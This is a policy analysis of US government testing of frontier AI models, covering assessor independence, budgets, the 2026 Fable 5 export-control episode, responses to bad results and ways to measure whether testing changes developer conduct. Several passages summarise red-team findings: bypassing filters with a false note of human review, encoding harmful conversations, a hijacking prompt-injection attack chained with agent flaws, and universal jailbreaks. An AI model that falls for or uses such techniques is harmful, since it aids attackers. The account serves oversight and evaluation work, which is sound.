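The Federation of American Scientists raised the concern that the NSA's director both sets the classified threshold and applies it. If the director set it too high, dangerous models would skip the month of testing and no outsider would notice. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a flaw for its own use rather than report it.

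Under the federation's proposal, the defence department would designate federally funded research centres as independent assessors. The candidates are MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Carnegie Mellon also developed the ExploitBench hacking test. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, which keeps them independent of developers' money. The procedure would resemble FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for federal use.

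The centres already work with the agencies that run the tests. The federation counts this as an advantage because the centres could start quickly, but it is also the proposal's weak point. The NSA belongs to the defence department, which would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work, so a centre that repeatedly contradicted the NSA would be criticising part of its main customer.

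The Gujarat experiment suggests a partial remedy. An office outside the defence department could assign an assessor to each model at random and pay it a flat fee from a separate fund. The assessor could also send any disagreement with the NSA to the intelligence committees of Congress, whose members can read classified reports. The NSA would then no longer be the only judge of its own threshold, although the public would still not see the evidence.

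### Money and staff

Even a fully independent tester needs enough staff and computing power to find problems. The federation's memo on a larger centre estimates what the work requires, though its author was arguing for expansion and its figures date from about mid-2025.

| | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10m a year | No permanent director as of November 2026 |
| UK AISI | About eight times as much, or roughly $80m a year | About two dozen researchers in February 2024, before later growth |
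| Larger American centre in the federation's memo | $67m–$155m a year, plus $155m–$275m to set up | 80–150 technical staff |

On these figures, CAISSI has between 6% and 15% of the annual budget it needs, while UK AISI's budget is within the estimated range. The cost of analysing what AI agents do suggests that the range is not too high. In six days at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research used computing credits worth about 4% of CAISSI's annual budget.

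Secure computing is a particular problem because some tests require a model's weights, so the government would have to host the model without letting a foreign intelligence service steal it. The memo recommends an isolated facility and cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, compared with 200,000 in xAI's Colossus cluster. The facility would need stronger security than any existing data centre or AI company has. Until the government builds one, it will have to run many tests on developers' own servers.

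Hiring also takes time, even with ample funding. The British team was well funded but still small in early 2024. The memo recommends special hiring powers and higher pay to compete with AI companies. Neither would fully make up for a ban on publishing, since researchers build their careers on published work.

A draft of the Great American AI Act would authorise $100m for the centre, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In late June, lawmakers tried to add something closer to that amount to a separate bill in the House Science Committee, but a procedural rule prevented them from formally introducing their amendments. Even if the amendments had passed, Congress would have had to vote separately to provide the money.

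## Deciding what follows a bad result

When testers find a serious flaw, a government can respond in many ways, from talking privately with the developer's engineers to issuing a legal order. In 2026 the American government tried most of these responses, usually without explaining beforehand what would prompt each one.

### The responses, from mildest to most forceful

| Response | Who decides | Standard | How a developer can contest it |
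|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | The developer | The testers' own judgement | Ignore it |
| Request to fix the flaw | Officials ask, the developer decides | None published in the US | Refuse, and risk a stronger response |
| Staged release to chosen users | Officials ask and may choose the users | None published in the US | Argue with the officials who asked |
| Delay of the whole launch | Officials ask, the developer decides | None in the June order, which gives no power to delay | Launch anyway |
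| Loss of government contracts | Purchasing agencies or the president | Procurement rules and contract terms | Sue |
| Legal order | The department with the power, which was Commerce in 2026 | The statute behind the order | Apply for a licence, or sue |

Government testers normally respond to a bad result by advising the developer privately, which requires no right of appeal. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the US centre and UK AISI attacked several early versions of the filters that guard Claude models and reported a range of weaknesses, which the company's engineers used to strengthen the filters.

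When officials ask a developer to fix a problem, they expect an answer. They should include the evidence in the request and set a deadline, so that the developer has something specific to dispute.

A staged release to trusted partners costs the developer less than a full delay because some customers can start paying at once, but unlike a full delay, it requires somebody to choose the partners. A full delay makes most sense when everyone knows roughly how long the repair will take, since otherwise it may become an indefinite ban.

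Losing contracts hurts only developers that sell to the government, or to companies that do. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using the company's models. It also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using the models on Pentagon work. No American business had received that label before, and Anthropic challenged it in court (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). The dispute was about how the Pentagon could use the models, so it is a poor precedent for responding to a bad test result. A government could more usefully write into its contracts that, if a test finds a serious problem, it will suspend purchases until the developer has fixed it.

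Developers can lawfully refuse any of these responses except a legal order, so a clear standard and a working appeal matter most for legal orders. The order that the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 had no clear standard and no working appeal.

### What the government had seen beforehand

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive work. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public with filters meant to block dangerous hacking requests.

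According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and none found a universal jailbreak. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic also told the government several times about the planned release, and the government did not object.

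Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials had told Anthropic its release would be the first test case for the executive order Trump had signed a week earlier. But the order did not define what counted as passing, so Anthropic could only infer from the government's silence that it had done well enough.

Some security officials were already uneasy about who had access to Mythos. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive it, many of them overseas, and the administration had approved the list. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan relay, one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. The Post also reported that the National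 Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable launched. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm's access when the government asked.

### Ninety minutes' notice

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, discovered the flaw when they found a way round Fable's safeguards while testing it after the launch. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials.

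At 1 p.m. on 12 June, the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models. An Anthropic source told Axios that the callers cited a national security threat but gave no details. Chief executive Dario Amodei and his colleagues argued that the bypass was minor. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

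The restriction covered foreigners living in America, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. According to Herrera and Nolan, the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

The two sides described the flaw very differently. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's prompts led Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same work to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried on the exploit wrote the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and said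 the researchers had asked the sort of questions that ordinary defenders ask.

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the government's account, given by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner had broken through the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted hacking ability of Mythos, and that Amodei declined when the administration asked him to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. The suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos may have been a second motive, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic said officials did not mention Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

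Anthropic has the better technical case on the public evidence, though it supplied most of that evidence. But the government's position had some basis. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and Fable differed from Mythos only in its safeguards, so a flaw in those safeguards mattered more than the same flaw in a weaker model. Officials also could not know within a day whether a narrow bypass would lead to a broader one.

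That would have justified a short pause while government testers checked Amazon's report. It is harder to see why the order also covered Mythos 5, which approved defenders were using to repair their systems. Nationality was also an odd basis for the restriction, since American criminals can use a jailbreak as well as foreign criminals can.

### Whether an answer is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department can impose this requirement at once, without publishing a proposal or inviting comments. It has often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

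Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One restricts exports for military intelligence use by certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country and identified no such use. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

More fundamentally, Anthropic may not be exporting anything when it answers a user's question. The "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in America as sending it to that person's home country. But a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

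The government could argue that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on enough of the first model's answers. According to the essay, this argument is weak because the deemed-export rule excludes finished software, even though a patient engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic and thought the legal framework at least plausible. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify. A ban on all foreign access would still depend on showing that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the point in dispute. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because members thought existing law did not cover it.

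Anthropic complied and negotiated. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. The export control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action, so a challenger has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Most regulated companies can challenge an agency's decision on much broader grounds.

### The terms on which access returned

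On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable, and Fable was publicly available again the next day.

Sobhan (2026) writes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by the American law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing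 them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

Anthropic published further commitments of its own. It will give government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will also lend the testers technical staff and provide computing power for government research. Both help a poorly funded testing centre, but they also make it more dependent on a company it is supposed to judge.

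Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also interrupts more harmless programming work. The company says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when the department's secretary imposed the ban, and he should have consulted them first.

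Taking part in testing gave Anthropic no assurance that it had passed. The penalty came after another company found a flaw in the released model, and officials judged the flaw by a standard they had not published. Anthropic had stated at launch that some narrow jailbreaks would probably always exist. If any of them can lead to a ban, stronger safeguards barely reduce the chance of a ban, so developers have little reason to pay for them, even when the penalty is very large.

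### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June, the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Officials had already previewed the model, and Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

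OpenAI agreed and began the limited release on 26 June. The company said it did not think such a process should "become the long-term default", as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later, and the wider release followed in July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

This intervention was much gentler, since OpenAI could plan for it and nobody lost a model they were already using. But the government published no finding about GPT-5.6, and the stated reason for the restriction was the model's capability, not a weakness in its safeguards. The restriction gave defenders time to prepare, which may well have justified it, but like the classified threshold, it did not reward better safeguards.

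### Who chooses the trusted partners

Anthropic and OpenAI had each chosen who got early access to their strongest hacking models, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through Daybreak. On 17 July, CNBC reported that the government would make that choice instead, through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Quartz (2026) reported that companies would need the government's approval before bringing partners into a launch.

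A White House official denied part of this, telling CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The denial and the report may both be accurate, because officials can approve a list of early users without approving the public launch that follows. But a model like Mythos 5 may never have a public launch, in which case approving the list effectively means approving the release.

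The framework that officials finished in August did not publicly settle the matter. Outsiders and much of the industry still did not know who the partners were, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify, and that various officials, rather than a single office, would carry out the 30-day reviews. A developer or would-be partner with a complaint may therefore struggle to find out who made the decision.

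A place on the list gives a company a head start on its competitors, so the choice is open to favouritism. In June, policy analysts told The Register that they were worried about several parts of the order, which gives officials a role in choosing partners (*Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*). The government could ease suspicions of favouritism by publishing the conditions for joining and giving written reasons to companies it turns down. It could still keep partners' names secret where an attacker might use them.

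### Whether such a programme is voluntary

The American scheme is legally voluntary and requires no licence. But after the ban on Fable, an administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos level or above would need to go through the administration. Another person familiar with the matter called the arrangement "a de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would not defy the White House.

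Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic and OpenAI had been sharing models with government testers since 2024, long before anyone threatened them with export controls. OpenAI was already working with officials on GPT-5.6 when the ban on Fable came. OpenAI still got its wider release even though Altman publicly called the process less than optimal. The ban's legal basis also looked doubtful enough that a developer who challenged it might have won.

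Few developers could risk refusing to cooperate. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry about a company whose products the government could turn off. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that a company already labelled a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse. Anthropic must now also cooperate to keep its models on the market, because Lutnick's letter allows the department to restore the controls if the company breaks its commitments.

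The programme is still close to voluntary for developers whose models are well below Mythos level, but for those at the frontier it is voluntary mainly in a formal sense. Everyone has seen what a developer can lose by refusing, or by doing something officials take for a refusal.

### Safety work, concealment or lobbying

The ban did lead to some safety work. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had a new filter, and it announced a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks and a team to watch for urgent reports at all hours. But it had doubled the number of people working on its safeguards against hacking in the month before launch, so it had evidently taken the problem seriously before the ban. The new filter targeted the technique that officials had complained about, which Anthropic said was not especially dangerous.

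The risk of concealment is greatest among the people who look for flaws. Amazon's researchers did what a good partner should do, and within days their report had contributed to a worldwide shutdown. A partner's lawyers might now advise against writing such findings down, and a developer might invite fewer outsiders to test its models. There is no public sign that this has happened, and Anthropic's new reporting programme suggests the opposite. The case also gave companies a reason to exaggerate flaws in a rival's models, since they have seen how much damage a call to the Treasury about a minor jailbreak might do.

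Lobbying is the easiest response to document. Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington two days after the order. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that more than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking for the controls to be lifted. When Lutnick restored access in June, he addressed his letters to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, rather than to Amodei. Spencer Fane took this as a sign that the two sides had negotiated around a political quarrel.

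Some of those meetings were surely about engineering, but nobody outside the talks can tell whether the controls ended because of the new filter, the promises or the better relationship. A developer in the same position would sensibly work on all three. Good relations can help with any future dispute, while a filter helps only with the flaw it blocks. If governments use coercion unpredictably, developers are therefore likely to do some safety work and somewhat more lobbying.

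### Four possible remedies

Published criteria would do the most to direct a developer's effort towards safety. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score very low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work.

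A government should not simply adopt a scale written by the companies it will judge, and this one covers only jailbreaks, not a model that attacks someone on its own initiative. But officials could set their own levels and publish the response to each without revealing how any jailbreak works. A narrow bypass might lead to a private request, while a universal jailbreak of a Mythos-level model might justify an immediate pause.

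Time limits would need to apply to both officials and developers. A developer can switch off a model in ninety minutes, but can hardly reproduce a technical report's findings and respond to them in that time. In an emergency, officials could order a pause and supply their evidence within, say, two days. The pause would end after ten days unless they renewed it and gave their reasons.

A time limit could also give developers some of the assurance that Anthropic lacked. At the end of the testing period, the testers would state in writing what they had examined, what they had found and whether they objected to the release. To act later, officials would need new evidence, such as a jailbreak the testers had not seen. The testers would also have to list what they had not examined, because otherwise an overworked team's silence would start to look like approval.

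Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for many of the same things in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which Representative Sam Liccardo's office published. Their 12 questions covered the evidence for the order, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and who could restore access. A government could answer most of these in a published procedure before the next case arises.

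Protecting developers that report flaws gives them less reason to hide them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer finds a serious flaw after launch and thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody else will find it. If discovery would cost the developer $300m, hiding the flaw has an expected cost of $90m. Unless the developer expects to lose less than that by reporting promptly, it is better off keeping quiet. Officials could promise not to use their strongest powers against a developer that reports a flaw within a few days and fixes it on an agreed schedule. They should withdraw the promise if the developer delays its report or doesn't fix the flaw. They should also extend similar protection to outside researchers.

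Court review is the best protection against a government that wants to punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety. A judge can examine classified evidence in private and does not have to consider whether the White House likes the company's chief executive. But courts are slow: Legion Legaltech filed its suit only a week before the controls ended, and by then Anthropic's customers had been without the models for 11 days. A judge could also do little if the law set no standard for how dangerous a model must be before the government can restrict it.

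Congress could let officials order a short pause on their own authority and require them to persuade a judge before extending it. This would be faster than the proposals that require the government to win in court before it can block a model, and it would harm a developer much less than an open-ended ban if the officials were wrong. The administration could adopt the other three remedies through its own published rules, but only a statute could give a developer a full court hearing to challenge an export control order.

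## Checking whether testing has changed developers' conduct

A developer that signs a testing agreement shows that it will let testers in. To judge whether testing makes models safer, a government has to compare what the developer does after a test with what it would have done without one.

### Four signs to look for

The effect of testing is easiest to recognise when testers report a flaw and the developer fixes it before release. To confirm this, an outsider needs the dates of the report, the fix and the launch, and a retest showing that the fix works. Even then, without the government's test, the developer might have found the flaw itself a week later, or a private tester might have reported it.

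A developer may also delay a launch or limit it to fewer users. Either step costs money, so it is more convincing than a promise. But companies miss launch dates for many reasons, such as a shortage of chips, and may cite extra safety work because it makes them look better. It helps to know what launch date the developer had planned before testing began.

A developer that expects a thorough test may strengthen its safeguards before it hands the model over. Stronger safeguards at that stage are the best evidence that a testing programme gives developers an incentive. A developer that fixes a flaw after a report may only have needed the information, whereas a stronger first version suggests that it prepared for the test. Testers can time how long an expert takes to break the first version they receive and compare that with earlier models. However, safeguards may also improve because the developer's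 engineers learn from experience, or because its models are getting better at hacking, which gives it its own reasons to strengthen them.

Finally, a developer may keep giving testers access after their findings have embarrassed it, perhaps because it values the findings or because they have never done it much harm. A refusal can also be misleading. Anthropic most likely kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI because of pressure from Washington, not because of a bad result.

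### The fixes of 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described their work with government testers. One case involved OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access, which helped it learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new flaws that, under certain conditions, would have let an attacker take control of the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

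CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. It then combined them with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The fix was very quick, but customers already had the product, so it does not count as a fix before release. It was also an easy case for a voluntary programme, because the fix took little time and the people at risk were OpenAI's own users.

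UK AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, trying to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from May 2025 through their launches in July and August. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes, models with some safeguards removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by retraining some filters, changing how it enforced its policies and closing gaps that had let harmful material through unchecked.

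OpenAI reported that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end of testing. By then, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. But OpenAI did not say how many fixes it made before each launch. It had also run more than 5,000 hours of other safeguard tests, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement was due to UK AISI.

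Anthropic described flaws that testers found in the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Testers could get past a filter by adding a false note that a human had reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched this. They also encoded a harmful conversation so that the filter missed it, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack. Restructuring usually takes much more work than a patch, so this is probably the best evidence in either company's account that testing changed a developer's conduct. Anthropic wrote that the testers found flaws both before and after release, but it did not date them or say how long the repairs took.

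The testers also relied on the developers' own accounts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) pointed readers to the two companies' posts for "concrete security improvements", and the UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* did the same. Much of the public evidence for the testers' success therefore came from the companies they had tested.

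### The record in 2026

In April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the jailbreak took testers six hours to develop and worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied. The institute then couldn't check the repaired version because the copy OpenAI provided had a fault.

GPT-5.6 followed in the summer. UK AISI tested its safeguards against use for hacking in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks in each, often within hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak the institute had reported. OpenAI released the model even though the institute expected to find similar jailbreaks with more testing.

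Four private testing organisations had been attacking the same safeguards since 3 June, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch. The company seems to respond to reports of jailbreaks regardless of who sends them. UK AISI found more jailbreaks, which is useful, but non-government testers can do that work too.

There is less evidence that OpenAI prepared better for the second test. The company said GPT-5.6's hacking safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, yet the institute still got past them within hours. The comparison is not quite fair because the testers had practised on GPT-5.5 and could see live filter results and the monitor's reasoning, which a real attacker could not see. Until testers start each round with the same access and similar experience, the time they take to break the safeguards will be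 a poor guide to how well a developer prepared.

| Product | Who found the flaw | Developer's response | When | Check on the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | CAISI and UK AISI | Patches and a redesign | Before and after release | Not described |
| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | Repair within one business day | After release | Not described |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biological safeguards | UK AISI | Many changes to filters and settings | Before and around release | UK AISI's favourable view, reported by OpenAI |
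| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | Several updates | Before release | UK AISI could not check the final version |
| GPT-5.6 | UK AISI | Work on each reported jailbreak | By launch | UK AISI expected to find more |
| Claude Fable 5 | Amazon | New filter | After release | A favourable view from CAISI, reported by Anthropic |

Fable belongs in the table as a contrast, because it shows what a government can achieve by force.

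The record on delays is similar. The clearest case of a government narrowing a release is OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, but that restriction was not based on any published finding of a flaw.

Two later decisions to hold back models appear to have been the companies' own. In September, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that in November Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he might wait longer if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January.

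No publicly known finding by a government tester has delayed an American launch by six weeks. Developers evidently hold some models back for their own reasons, so a delay after a government test may have had another cause. The summer's restrictions may also have made both companies more cautious, but that caution would come from the government's power to punish rather than from its tests.

OpenAI's record on continued participation is better. After the embarrassing result in April, it gave UK AISI more access, including GPT-5.6's full reasoning, which the institute had not had for GPT-5.5. Later it let the institute test Astra. But neither jailbreak finding is known to have delayed a launch or lost OpenAI a contract, so nobody knows whether it would keep participating after a finding that did.

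### What the White House study measured

The most systematic check on developers' conduct so far covers their voluntary commitments rather than government testing. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the Biden administration's commitments. They turned eight broad commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately, agreed on about 76%, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

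The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On third-party reporting, the average was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero.

That 34.4% measures how companies reward people who report flaws, not how well they cooperate with outside testers. It is based on whether a company offers bounties, contests or prizes, and whether its existing bounty programme covers AI systems. A company could do well on both without ever showing a government an unreleased model.

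Another question, whether companies share information with governments, is closer to government testing. Wang and colleagues gave that point only to OpenAI and Anthropic, because both had signed agreements with the US institute. The point therefore measures whether a company signed an agreement and doesn't measure what it did with the test results.

Without it, OpenAI would still have come first and Anthropic would have tied with Google for second. So the first two developers to accept American testing were also among the best at keeping, or at least documenting, their other promises. Anyone who compared developers that joined with those that didn't might credit testing with a difference that had other causes. The same problem appears within the study. The seven companies that signed the commitments first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed next, but the researchers suspect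 that the early signers' business practices already suited the promises better.

The study has no scores from before the companies signed, so it can't show whether the promises changed anything. It also gives no credit for work a company kept private. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such a promise, partly to show whether the promise led them to change anything.

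### How developers use government testing

Developers use their work with governments to improve their reputations. OpenAI wrote that outside analysis "builds accountability and trust" and listed wider adoption of AI among the results of the collaboration. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* names UK AISI and CAISI among the organisations that have tested its models. The entry does not give their findings, so any reputational benefit it brings comes from taking part in testing rather than from the results.

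A company can seek publicity and still improve its product. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, on a filter that detects attempts to misuse Claude for nuclear purposes. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* presents the project as a way to make models more trustworthy, but the company had also used the filter on real conversations.

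Model reports contain some unflattering results. OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI had broken GPT-5.6's hacking safeguards in every round, which OpenAI would be unlikely to publish if it wanted only praise. But it put the result deep inside a long document whose introduction called the safeguards "our most robust yet".

Developers also use test results in disputes with the government. CIO Dive, a publication for corporate technology managers, repeated Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers considered Fable's safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gained some status with potential customers from the test results, though they had to trust its account of what the testers thought.

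There is very little public evidence that customers or investors act on government testing. The prediction that banks will start asking suppliers about federal tests came from a man who sells compliance tools. Investors have good reason to care whether the government might switch off a company's product, but that is different from rewarding a good test result. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, customers and funders respond to published scores only because the researchers built that response into the model. Observing such a response in real markets would require sales figures for the developer and its rivals from before and after a result was published.

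### Why forty evaluations may change nothing

NIST reported in May 2026 that CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations. That count measures CAISI's activity, but not how many evaluations found a serious flaw or what developers did about it. For example, CAISI tested GPT-5.5 before release and found no broad increase in dangerous biological ability and only a marginal increase in hacking ability compared with earlier OpenAI models. Those results may have reassured officials, but they gave OpenAI no obvious reason to change the model.

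Suppose one programme tests 40 models and finds ten serious flaws, and developers fix eight of them before release. If the developers already knew about six of those eight, the programme led to at most two of the fixes. Suppose another programme tests 15 models and leads to six fixes that developers would not otherwise have made. It has achieved more with less than half the testing.

The number of flaws that testers find is not a good measure of whether developers have changed their conduct. Testers should find fewer flaws each year if developers prepare carefully because they expect a hard test, but testers would also find fewer if their team had lost its best staff. To tell which has happened, a government needs an independent measure of how strong a model's safeguards were when it first arrived for testing.

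### A study that could find an effect

Researchers could compare safeguards in areas that governments test with safeguards in areas they don't. In *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, Dille (November 2026) reported that Government Accountability Office investigators had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed attack plans despite the products' safeguards. Attack planning might therefore serve as an untested area, provided the researchers excluded plans involving hacking or biological or chemical weapons.

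A comparison at a single date would not be enough, because safeguards differ between areas for other reasons. GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught about 95% of the dangerous biology cases in OpenAI's own evaluation but only 81% of the hacking cases, and governments test both areas. The study should compare changes over time instead. Suppose that an expert's time to find a jailbreak rises from two hours to 12 in a tested area, and from two hours to four in an untested one. The first is a sixfold increase and the second a twofold one, so testing might account for a threefold improvement:

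(12 ÷ 2) ÷ (4 ÷ 2) = 3

This estimate could be too high if the developer moved engineers out of the untested area to prepare for the test, or too low if its engineers built a general filter that also protected the untested area.

Another approach is to compare companies by when they signed. OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American centre in August 2024, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and Meta had still not signed in late June. Researchers could check whether safeguards at the three companies that signed in 2026 improved faster after May than those at the other three. But even if those three all improved more than the others, the result would have a one in 20 chance of happening by luck, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six. The June order and the restrictions on Fable also came within weeks of the new agreements, so the effects of all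 three would be hard to separate.

A randomised study would give a much clearer answer. Three months before a developer hands over a model, testers could randomly assign three of six kinds of misuse to a high-priority group. They would tell the developer that each high-priority kind had an 80% chance of a full government test, and each of the others a 20% chance. Preparing for a high-priority test would then be worth four times as much to the developer as preparing for one of the others, but the developer would still have some reason to work on all six.

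When the model arrived, a separate team would spend up to ten hours trying to break the safeguards against each kind of misuse. It would record how long each break took before anyone told the developer about a flaw, then report everything it had found. If the prospect of a test changes what developers do, the safeguards in the high-priority group should take longer to break.

With 12 models a year, the team would make 72 attempts, half of them in the high-priority group, which would take at most 720 hours of expert work. If the times typically varied by a factor of two or three within each group, the study would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The true chance would be somewhat lower, because one filter may protect against several kinds of misuse and some safeguards would not be broken within the ten hours allowed for each attempt. Developers would also have to agree to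 take part, and those that did might be the ones that already prepare well.

| Data | Who has it | Why the study needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned launch date, filed before testing | Developer | To recognise a delay |
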